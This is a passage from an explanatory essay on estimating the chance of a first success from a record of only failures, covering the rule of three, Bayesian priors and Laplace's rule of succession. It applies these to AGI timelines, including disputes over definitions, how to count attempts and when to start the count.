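# How to forecast a first success from a record of only failures, with general AI as the main case

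## What a record of failures can and cannot show

Forecasting a first success means estimating the probability of an event that people have attempted or watched for but never seen. A hospital faces this problem when a new operation has caused no deaths, an airline when it has never had a fatal crash, and a research field when it has not yet reached its original goal. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem because the numerator in "successes over attempts" is zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, treat an observed rate of zero as a sign that the probability is low, not that it is zero.

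A success rate of zero accurately describes a record of only failures, but it is a poor forecast. The rate is the same after one failed attempt as after a century of them, and as a forecast it means that every later attempt is certain to fail. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had discovered working with the company's model Claude. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that they had verified it with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). This case is enough to show that success can follow a long record of only failures.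 It can't show how often that happens, because it was chosen for ending in success.

The main case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. This definition follows Davidson (2021), *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which also dates the field of AI from a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956. The forecast needs a fixed definition because some people think AGI has already arrived. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, notes that neither named a definition or a test. A forecaster who holds that no system yet meets Davidson's definition has 70 failed years to work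 with, from 1956 to the end of 2026, and must estimate the chance of success by the end of 2036.

### Trials, priors and hazard rates

A trial is one unit of opportunity for success. In the AGI example it is a calendar year, but it could also be a project or a fixed percentage increase in effort. Let p be the chance that a single trial succeeds. Suppose for now that p is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent, so a failure in one year doesn't change the real chance of success in the next.

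Nobody knows p, so a forecaster spreads belief over the values it might take. The prior is that spread of belief before the record comes in, and the posterior is the spread afterwards. Davidson illustrates the difference with a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar country and sees ten dry days. If the traveller began by thinking the chance of rain on any given day was 1 in 2, Davidson's method lowers it to 1 in 12. If the traveller began with 1 in 50, the same ten days lower it only to 1 in 60, so the two estimates still differ by a factor of five.

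Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior. The forecaster multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis about p by the probability of the observed record if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. For a run of n failures, this probability is (1 − p)^n, because each trial fails with probability 1 − p and all n must fail.

Suppose the forecaster initially gives equal probability to two hypotheses, one that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year and the other that it has a 0.1% chance. Seventy failures in a row have a probability of about 2.8% under the first hypothesis and 93% under the second. After those failures, the first hypothesis has a probability of about 3% and the second about 97%.

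The hazard rate is the chance of success in the next unit of time or effort, given no success so far. If p were known and constant, the hazard rate would stay at p. When a forecaster is unsure of p, each failure makes lower values more likely, so the hazard rate the forecaster should use falls even though p itself has not changed. The chance of success by 2036 is one minus the product of the chances of failing in each of the ten years. A steady hazard rate of 1% a year gives 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%.

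### The limit from above

How high could p be, given 70 failures? Any value short of certainty could have produced them, but high values would have made them a freak. The usual convention draws the line where the record would have had a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p is very nearly 3, and

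p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a 1983 article for doctors on what to conclude when nothing has gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons reporting series of operations without a death to use it when n is above 30. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With n = 70, this gives 4.2% a year, and the rule of three gives 4.3%.

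Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example shows how loose the limit can be. An old contrast agent, a substance that patients receive before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. None of the first 167 patients who receive a new agent have such a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 1.8%, so the new agent's risk could still be twelve times the old one's.

The 95% attached to this limit means that if p were 4.2% or more, a run of 70 failures would occur at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that p lies below 4.2%. Calculating that probability requires a prior, and the derivation doesn't use one. The 5% threshold is a convention, and a forecaster who uses 1% instead gets a limit of 6.4% a year.

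### No limit from below

Nothing in the same arithmetic gives a lower limit. The table applies it to a range of possible values of p.

| True chance per year | Chance of 70 failures in a row | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06% | 65% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 40% |
| 4.2% | 5% | 35% |
| 1% | 49% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 0.001% |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

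Down the middle column, the probability of the record rises quickly and then levels off near 1. Once p is small enough for 70 failures to be the expected result, making it smaller still hardly improves the fit. For example, a forecaster might start out thinking that a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year and a chance of 1 in a million a year are equally likely to be right. After 70 failures, Bayes' rule gives the first about 48% and the second about 52%. The record has barely helped the forecaster choose between them, even though their forecasts for 2036 differ by a factor of a thousand.

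Medical statisticians face the same asymmetry. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson imagine a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors and sees no harm in the first 100. They write that the true risk could be zero or close to it, but could also be as high as 3%.

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) shows that a long enough run of failures can justify asserting that p, the chance of success on each trial, is below a small tolerance, ε, but that no run can justify asserting that p is zero. The analyst chooses ε and an acceptable error rate, and the number of consecutive failures needed is the smallest n for which (1 − ε)^n falls below that rate. With a 5% error rate, a tolerance of 1% takes 299 failures and a tolerance of 0.5% takes 598. At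 one trial a year, AI researchers would have to keep failing until the end of 2255 before their record alone justified putting the chance of AGI below 1% a year.

Chang adds that an estimate close to zero should be stable before anyone acts on it. In one of the paper's simulations, a risk falls to about 1.5% around the fiftieth step and then climbs back to 12%. A rule that checked only whether the estimate was close to zero gave the all-clear in 99.9% of the runs. When Chang also required a steady path and a narrow range of uncertainty, the figure fell to 10.7%. This result somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the simulation measures steadiness by comparing each value with the average of the next five, which a forecaster deciding today would not have. Even so, it is a real error to assume that a low chance will stay low, because it can rise later.

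### What has to come from outside the record

So any forecast above zero needs an assumption that the failures do not supply. Forecasters sometimes hide that assumption inside a formula. Quigley and colleagues propose estimating the risk as 2/(5n) after n trials without the event, which approximates the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected error. For 70 failed years, this gives 0.57% a year, or 5.6% by 2036. Someone who used the rule-of-three limit as an estimate would get 35% by 2036 from the same record. The results differ only because the first formula is meant to keep the worst-case expected error small, while the second is meant to give an upper limit on the risk.

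Using a prior meant to express no knowledge does not avoid this problem. Winkler and colleagues reanalysed the data on the 167 patients using a family of "noninformative" priors that treat success and failure alike. The 95% upper bound on p ranged from 1.8% to arbitrarily close to zero, depending on the prior. These priors would give similar results with plentiful data, but they can give very different ones when there are no successes, and Winkler and colleagues conclude that they are not really noninformative here. They prefer a prior based on what doctors already know. Their prior centres on the old agent's risk of 0.15% and allows only a 5% chance that the new agent's risk is more than five times as high. With this prior, the 95% upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

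Using the upper limit as a forecast does not always err on the safe side, as an example from Winkler and colleagues shows. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after some 13,000 correct negatives. With no false positives on record, the rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Putting that limit into Bayes' rule gives Casey a chance of under 2% of having the disorder. A false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which the three derived from the record and expert advice, gives about 5%. The cautious limit on false positives had made the disorder look too unlikely. An upper limit on the yearly chance of AGI can mislead in the same way, so a planner who needs a probability should use the average over the whole posterior.

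How much the 70 failures should lower a forecast also depends on the outside assumption. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence for a very low forecast. In that framework, a 2020 estimate below about 5% for success by 2036 has to rest mainly on a belief that someone could have held before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. That belief may be correct, but it needs a defence other than the decades of failure.

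Even the upper limit assumes that p stays the same from year to year. Suppose instead that AGI was impossible for the first 60 years, perhaps because computers were too weak, and that each of the last ten years carried a 25% chance. Ten failures in a row would then have a probability of 5.6%, so this history passes the same test that a constant 5% a year fails. If the 25% chance continued, the probability of success by 2036 would be 94%. The 70 failures limit the average annual chance over the period they cover, but they constrain later years only to the extent that those years resemble that period.

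A forecaster should first decide what counts as a success, what counts as one trial, and when the record of failures starts, because n depends on all three. Counting months instead of years leaves the upper limit about the same, since 840 failed months give a limit of 0.36% a month, which is again about 4.2% a year. Counting projects or computing power instead of time can change the limit a good deal.

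The second decision is what starting chance to use, meaning the probability of success on the first trial. Laplace's rule of succession, the best-known formula for this problem, sets it at one half, and much of the dispute over AGI forecasts is about what should replace that figure. The third decision is whether the chance of success stays constant or changes with time and effort. Several answers to these questions will usually look defensible, so the fourth decision is how to combine the resulting models, including one in which success never comes.

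The last step is to check the result against what else the forecaster knows. Davidson starts from a person who goes into isolation in 1956 and learns only, once a year, how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI. A forecaster in 2026 also knows how long other first successes took and what AI systems can already do.

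## Deciding what counts as a success, an attempt and the start

Under some definitions of AGI, the record since 1956 already contains a success, which leaves nothing to forecast.

### What counts as success

A system can be general without being especially capable. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality as enough for AGI. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. For a forecaster who accepts their standard, the record of failures ended in 2023 or earlier.

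Greg Brockman's remarks about "the AGI era" are harder to use. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of OpenAI's September briefing introducing GPT-6 Astra. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI achieved, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A forecaster can't score a claim like this, because no result would show it to be false.

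Astra's test results don't show whether it meets Davidson's definition either. The AGI Society reports Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a program must work out the goals and workings of unfamiliar environments without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. But it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. Showing that Astra meets the definition would require comparing its performance and cost with a human's across nearly all cognitive work, and no accepted test does that. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

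Several of the people who deny that AGI has arrived use other standards too. Joscha Bach, a researcher whom Musser interviewed, objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet, or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. Under Davidson's definition, that would matter only if the system cost more to run than a human costs to employ. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, finds that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. Davidson's definition doesn't require more than human ability, so evidence against Astra would have to be something that Goertzel can do and Astra can't. He mentions a creative spark.

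Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the proof does not mean AGI has arrived, because AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. But no mathematician had managed the proof alone, so needing help doesn't show that Claude is below human level. Stronger evidence that it is comes from the months Alpöge spent on cognitive work that, in Marcus's view, current AI could not have done. How much this counts depends on which human the AI is compared with. Davidson's wording is "as well as any human", which could refer to an ordinary person or to the best expert in each field. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that in October 2026 Hassabis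 expected it within two to three years.

Forecasting sites avoid some of this trouble by writing down criteria in advance. Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about general AI. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, said that models had met three of the four weak criteria (Blockchain.News, *Metacalculus Bet Update*, 2026). They had passed a weak form of the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in conversation, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, and a college admissions exam. Only a classic Atari video game remained. But Mollick credited these results to three different models, and abilities spread over several systems do not make one general system. The AGI Society makes this point about Astra, since OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came from a more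 capable internal model rather than from Astra.

Metaculus's harder question, whose criteria Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, does require a single system. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and participants can send images and audio. It must also be able to assemble a detailed model car, given suitable robotic hardware. Davidson's definition covers only cognitive tasks, so a program could meet it without meeting the Metaculus criteria.

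| Standard for success | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General ability through language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Success by 2023 |
| "The AGI era" (Brockman) | Success in 2026, with no stated test |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Only failures; an estimate from earlier in 2026 was September 2027 |
| General AI (Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*) | Only failures; the estimate in November was April 2030 |
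| Nearly all cognitive tasks at human level and cost (Davidson) | Only failures, as the AGI example assumes |

Whichever standard a forecaster chooses has to stay fixed. Musser recalls that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between human and machine with every advance, such as victory at chess or Go. Someone who keeps doing this will never record a success, whether the original goal was easy or hard. The opposite mistake is to count 70 failures under a strict definition and then use them to forecast success under a looser one. For example, those failures are weak evidence of when a program will master an Atari game.

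### What counts as an attempt

A reader's comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, objects that even the "first trial" is not clear-cut. Three of the best-known projects illustrate this difficulty when each project counts as one attempt, which seems the natural way to count.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver in 1957, aiming for a single method that would solve many kinds of problem. The program compared its current position with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce a difference between them. A handful of researchers developed it over about a decade. It eventually handled eleven kinds of task, including logic puzzles and simple integrals, but only after a person had translated each one into terms it could use. It showed that one method could serve several purposes,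 but it fell far short of Davidson's definition.

Japan's Fifth Generation project was far larger. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 and spent more than $400 million over ten years. Its engineers set out to build computers that could carry out many logical inferences at once, and its planners hoped that such machines would hold conversations, translate, and reason like experts. The engineers built working parallel computers, but Japan's computer industry had little use for them, and the project didn't produce the hoped-for machines that could converse and translate.

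Cyc began in the United States in 1984. Douglas Lenat planned to write down common-sense knowledge by hand until the program had enough of it to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and had taken well over 1,000 person-years, but it was still not generally intelligent. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) lists Cyc among the projects active that year.

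Their survey updated Baum's (2017) *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, the first of its kind. The number of active projects identified rose from 45 in 30 countries in 2017 to 72 in 37 countries in 2020, mostly because the search improved. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, of which 57 were still active in 2020 and 13 had stopped. The other 15 projects in the 2020 count were additions. They regard their counts as lower bounds because they relied on public information and searched mainly in English. They also left out many projects that professed an interest in AGI but showed no other sign of working on it.

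Both surveys list projects that were still running, so neither is a list of failures. They define AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and the 2020 survey notes that such AI need not be very advanced. Some of these projects could reach their own goal without meeting Davidson's definition.

A project that is still running has not failed. Statisticians call it "censored", meaning observation stopped before the outcome was known, as when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive. Cyc had gone 36 years without success by 2020, which is evidence that its method was not a quick route to AGI, but it could still have succeeded. It supplies 36 failures if each trial is a year of work on a project, but none yet if each trial is a whole project. Leaving out unfinished projects also biases the sample toward failure, because teams often abandon hopeless ideas quickly,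 while a project that will eventually succeed may need decades.

Projects that share a method are not independent trials. Suppose there is an even chance that a certain method can produce AGI and that, if it can, each project using it has a 10% chance of success. The first project's chance is 5%. If ten projects try the method and fail, the probability that it can work drops from 50% to 26%, and the eleventh project's chance falls to 2.6%. A project with an unrelated method and the same starting odds would still have a 5% chance. The General Problem Solver, the Fifth Generation project and Cyc all relied on explicit symbols and hand-written rules, whereas the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that learn from data. The three projects are therefore strong evidence against repeating the symbolic approach and much weaker evidence about AGI in general.

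A shortage of computing power could also have been a common cause of their failures. Davidson estimates that computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable in about 2000, after two of the three had ended. If that shortage was the obstacle, every project before then failed for the same reason, and counting each one separately exaggerates how much people have learned from the failures. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found that many projects overlapped because they shared staff or a parent organisation, or worked together.

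The largest projects in the 2020 survey had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest, so counting projects equally would give a two-person start-up the same weight as DeepMind. Weighting projects by staff is better but still imperfect, because a hundred small teams can't necessarily do what one large team can, especially if success requires a training run that no small team could afford. A later section measures trials by effort instead.

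These choices affect the estimate a great deal. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next trial a 1/(n+2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. If each finished project is a trial, the General Problem Solver, the Fifth Generation project and the 13 projects that stopped between 2017 and 2020 make 15 failures, so the next project has a 1/17 chance of success, or 5.9%. The true number of failures must be higher, since these surveys cover only a few years. Mistakenly counting the 57 unfinished projects as failures would raise the total to 72 and lower the estimate to 1.4%.

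Now suppose the forecaster counts only projects resembling the next serious attempt, which will probably come from a large company training neural networks with a great deal of computing power. Fitzgerald and colleagues list the four largest projects of 2020 as DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic projects in Lausanne (Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project). Both academic projects have since ended. If the forecaster counts them because of their size, n is 2 and the formula gives 25%. If the forecaster excludes them because they focused on modelling the brain, n is 0 and the formula gives 50%.

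That 50% is the starting chance built into Laplace's formula, which no failure has yet reduced, so it isn't a finding about AGI. Restricting the count to close matches removes irrelevant failures but also most of the evidence, and the answer then depends more on the prior. These chances are per project, so a forecast for 2036 would also require an estimate of how many such projects will finish by then.

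Treating each calendar year as an attempt avoids several of these problems, because every year ends and nobody disputes how many have passed. But it gives a year in which a few dozen researchers worked on AI the same weight as 2026.

### When the count begins

Davidson defines the starting date as a time before which failures provide very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. The usual choices of starting date give very different counts of failures.

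| Starting date | Reason for choosing it | Failed years by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 7,025 |
| 1650 | Philosophers were starting to represent rational thought as a system of symbols | 376 |
| 1945 | The first digital computer | 81 |
| 1956 | AI became a research field | 70 |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable | 26 |

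Defining AGI as a computer program is a reason to prefer the three later dates. Before digital computers existed, every attempt was certain to fail, however easy AGI might later turn out to be. The argument for 1956 over 1945 is that by 1956 there was a field with AGI among its central aims. Only a few individuals were thinking about the problem in the 11 years between, so leaving those years out loses little evidence.

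Choosing 2000 as the start date is more contentious, because it discards 44 years in which people were trying to build AGI. Someone who believes that AGI needs about as much computing power as a brain has good reason to discard them. But researchers at the time thought AGI was possible. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. If that prediction was reasonable, the lack of AGI in 1985 was informative, and a forecaster shouldn't ignore it merely because it lowers the estimate. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires, so it makes sense to divide the weight between the two dates. Davidson's central estimate puts 85% on 1956 and 15% on 2000.

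The argument from computing power can lead to an even later start. Davidson considers the hypothesis that developers would have to run an AGI for at least two weeks to find and fix its faults. If matching the brain takes about 10^15 operations a second, two weeks would take roughly 10^21 operations. On this view, failures began to count only when developers could use that much computation on a single system, which happened very recently.

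The argument for starting in 5000 BC is that AGI would complete a project as old as society, since it would let people automate all their work. Even if that is right, a year in the Bronze Age offered far less opportunity for invention than a year in the twentieth century, so Davidson weights each year by world population, world economic growth, or growth in French income per person, a proxy for technological progress. He scales the weights so that an average year between 1956 and 2020 counts as one trial. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 168, 220 or 139 trials, depending on the measure. Adding the 70 years since 1956 gives between 209 and 290 failures instead of 7,025. How much the starting date changes the final probability depends on the probability assigned to success on the first trial, which a later section covers.

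### Whether the failures are evidence at all

If AGI had appeared in 1985, nobody in 2026 would be asking when the first one will arrive. According to one objection, this makes the whole record worthless as evidence, because anyone who asks the question will find only failures, whether AGI is easy or hard, and an observation that was bound to occur can't favour one hypothesis over the other.

The objection applies to the content of the record but not to its length. A forecaster asking this question was certain to find no success, but it was not certain that anyone would still be asking in 2026. Imagine 1,000 research goals that people began to pursue in 1956. Half are fairly easy and half are hard, with yearly chances of success of 5% and 0.1%, as in the earlier Bayes' rule example. By the end of 2026, all but about 14 of the easy goals would have been reached, while about 466 of the hard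 ones would remain. A forecaster who looked only at unreached goals would find 70 failures for every one of them. Yet only about 3% of those goals would be easy, because researchers would already have reached most of the easy ones. Bayes' rule gave the same figure earlier, so looking only at unreached goals does not cancel the evidence.

A record of failures is harder to interpret if a success would have killed everyone who could have observed it. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors should infer from their own survival. But Davidson's definition of AGI doesn't imply that it would kill everyone as soon as it appeared. A forecaster who thinks people would probably have survived to record an AGI built in 1985 can treat most of the evidence from the failures in the ordinary way.

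The fact that someone is asking about AGI now might also be a reason to expect it earlier. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's study, notes that many more people are interested in the timing of AI near the end of the wait than at the beginning. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, the median member of this group lives just one doubling before it arrives, so on this argument someone asking now should expect AGI fairly soon.

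This reasoning requires forecasters to treat themselves as random draws from everyone who will ever ask. It would also lead them to conclude that AGI was about one doubling away, whether it was one doubling away or ten. Most forecasters would be nearly right, because most live near the end of the growth, but the method would be wrong for most of the period. Interest in AI can also grow for reasons unrelated to how close AGI is, as it did in the 1980s, when the Fifth Generation project prompted rival programmes abroad. If interest is growing now because AI systems are improving, the improvement is better evidence, and a forecaster who counts both counts the same evidence twice.

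## Applying the rule of succession

Counting calendar years from 1956 under Davidson's definition of AGI gives 70 failures and no successes. Laplace's rule of succession turns that count into a probability by assuming that every year has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the record begins, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call the second assumption a uniform prior.

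### Deriving the rule

If the forecaster knew p, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n. Without knowing p, the forecaster has to average this over all the values p might take. Under a uniform prior the average is a simple integral:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

So before any trial takes place, the chance of one failure is 1/2, the chance of two in a row is 1/3, and the chance of 70 in a row is 1/71. By the same formula, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the chance of n + 1 failures by the chance of n gives the chance that the next trial fails, given that the first n did:

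(n + 1)/(n + 2)

The chance that the next trial succeeds is one minus this, or 1/(n + 2). With n = 70, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/72, about 1.4%.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) uses the same method to derive the general rule that, after s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial will succeed is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the success rate after adding one "virtual" success and one "virtual" failure to the record. Since the record for AGI has no successes, only the virtual success keeps the estimate above zero.

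Under the uniform prior, there is also a 95% probability that p is below 4.2% a year after 70 failures, a statement the rule of three could not support. The forecast of 1.4% is the average of p over the posterior.

### Extending the forecast to 2036

Each further failure lowers the chance for the year after it, from 1/72 in 2027 to 1/81 in 2036. The chance of getting through all ten years without AGI is therefore

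71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves a 10/81 chance of success by the end of 2036, or 12.3%. A forecaster who forgot to update and used 1/72 for all ten years would get 13.1%.

After n failures, the chance of no success in z further trials is (n + 1)/(n + z + 1). *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) uses this formula to show some odd consequences of the rule. One is that the next n + 1 trials always have an even chance of containing a success, which for AGI means a 50% chance by the end of 2097. As z grows, the chance of success approaches 100%, so the rule gives zero probability to AGI never arriving. Haldane's rule, which a later section covers, gives that possibility some weight from the start.

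When Davidson applied Laplace's rule in 2021, there had been 64 years without AGI. The rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. The second figure has since fallen to 12% only because more years have passed without AGI. Failed years so far and years remaining until the end of 2036 always add up to 80, so the chance is the number of years remaining divided by 81. It was 16/81 in 2021 and is 10/81 now. Each year without AGI lowers it by 1.2 percentage points, whatever else happens in AI research.

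### The sunrise and the rule's critics

The rule grew out of an argument about whether experience can justify predictions at all, a problem David Hume stated clearly in 1748. According to Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989), the clergyman Thomas Bayes had worked out at least the basic mathematics of an answer by the end of 1749. His friend Richard Price published it in 1764, after Bayes's death. Pierre-Simon Laplace, apparently working independently, stated the rule itself in 1774.

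Laplace gave his best-known illustration forty years later. He took recorded history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. Later writers mocked him for this, often leaving out his next remark, that the odds are incomparably higher for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Augustus De Morgan, who popularised Laplace's work in England, likewise described the rule as covering only "pure induction", in which the forecaster knows nothing beyond the run of results. Outside knowledge raises the odds of another sunrise. For AGI, it could lower or raise the odds of success, since ambitious research projects usually take a long time but AI systems are improving quickly.

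The logician John Venn named the rule, choosing "succession" because he refused to call it a rule of induction. He argued that repetition could not justify a prediction without a further assumption, and he gave examples in which a run of successes makes another success less likely. A run of failures can also make success more likely. Suppose a key is certain to be in one of ten drawers. If the first nine are empty, it must be in the tenth, but Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/11. AI researchers are in a similar position to the extent that failed projects eliminate wrong methods from a limited set.

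The economist John Maynard Keynes attacked the principle of indifference, which underlies the uniform prior. The principle assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when nothing favours one of them, so it makes the first trial as likely to succeed as to fail. William Stanley Jevons had illustrated it with the statement "a platythliptic coefficient is positive", whose adjective means nothing to the reader. Keynes asked whether every statement in Arabic therefore had a probability of one half for people who knew no Arabic. Zabell adds that understanding the description of an event requires some knowledge of it, so no one is ever in the total ignorance that the principle assumes. Anyone who understands the definition of AGI, for example, knows that it describes a huge undertaking.

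The principle of indifference can also give inconsistent probabilities when an event has parts. Suppose AGI requires solving two independent problems. If the principle is applied to each problem, each has a 1/2 chance of being solved in the first year, so AGI has a 1/4 chance. If it is applied to AGI as a whole, the chance is 1/2. The principle provides no basis for choosing between these descriptions.

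According to *Not only defended but also applied* (2010), a paper on hostility to Bayesian statistics, critics of the sunrise argument have worried too much about the prior. The bigger problem is the assumption that the sun has the same chance of rising every day and that the days are independent. Rathmanner and Hutter repeat an old example of this kind of assumption failing, in which Laplace's rule gives a 10-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance.

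A weaker assumption would be enough. Zabell traces how W. E. Johnson and then Bruno de Finetti replaced the unknown constant chance with what statisticians now call exchangeability, meaning that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. Take the 80 years from 1957 to 2036, and suppose that every total number of successes from 0 to 80 is equally likely. If order makes no difference, the chance that all 80 years fail is 1/81 and the chance that the first 70 fail is 1/71. Dividing the first chance by the second gives 71/81 again, without using p. But exchangeability is still a strong assumption. A forecaster in 1956 would have had to think that if exactly one of those years brought a success, it was as likely to be 1957 as 2036, however much computers improved in between.

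*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) revives an objection by the philosopher Karl Popper to this way of learning from experience. When two hypotheses both predict a record with certainty, the record cannot change their relative odds. Suppose one hypothesis is that AGI is impossible, and another is that it is impossible until some missing technology arrives in 2030 and easy afterwards. Under both, the 70 failures so far were certain. Someone who thought the first hypothesis twice as likely as the second in 1956 should still think so, even though the two imply opposite forecasts for 2036. This result, which Popper called "shattering", is better understood as a limit on what the record contains than as a fault in Bayes' rule. The limit does not show in Laplace's rule because the rule gives neither hypothesis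 any weight. Its uniform prior assigns zero probability to p being exactly 0, and its constant p excludes a sudden change in 2030.

Davidson defends models of this kind by arguing that nobody has to take the trials literally. Each model amounts to a probability distribution over how long AGI will take, and forecasters can judge that distribution directly. Laplace's rule looks bad when judged this way, because it gives the first success in year k a probability of 1/(k(k + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first year, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

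### An even chance in the first year

A forecaster using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Even optimists of the time expected it to take longer, and Simon's 1965 prediction allowed twenty years. The same 1956 forecast would have given AGI a 70/71, or 98.6%, chance of arriving by the end of 2026. The actual record of no successes therefore had a probability of 1.4%, well under the 5% cutoff used in the rule of three to reject a possibility as too improbable.

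Davidson points out that the 70 failures since then only partly correct the mistake. Under Laplace's rule, the failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. But there was already reason for doubt before the first failure, because very ambitious projects rarely succeed in any given year, and this should lower the forecast further. For example, starting from a chance of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 2 would cut the 12.3% for 2036 to 5.6%. The next section discusses what the starting figure should be.

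The inflated starting probability distorts the forecast more when the count begins late. If failures count only from 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, there are 26 of them, and the rule gives a 10/37, or 27%, chance of success by 2036. Part of the increase reflects the argument for the later date. But the rule also gives 2001 a 50% chance of success, and there have been fewer failures since then to lower the estimate.

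### Dependence on the unit of time

A trial in the AGI example doesn't have to last a year. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem this causes with two seismologists, Ada and Byron, who have watched a region for a decade without recording an earthquake and want to estimate the chance that the next decade will also pass without one.

Ada treats the decade as one trial. She has seen one trial without an earthquake, so the chance of another is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3. Byron treats it as ten one-year trials and multiplies ten yearly chances:

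11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21

That is about 52%, which makes Byron's chance of an earthquake 48%. Ada's is 33%, even though she has the same data and uses the same formula. They disagree because the uniform prior means something different for each of them. Before seeing any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, while Byron's yearly version gave it only 1/11.

One way to remove the arbitrary unit is to keep shortening the trials. Suppose each trial lasts u years. Then T failed years contain T/u trials, and the next t years contain t/u more. Putting these numbers into the formula for several trials, and multiplying top and bottom by u, gives

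chance of no success = (T + u)/(T + t + u)

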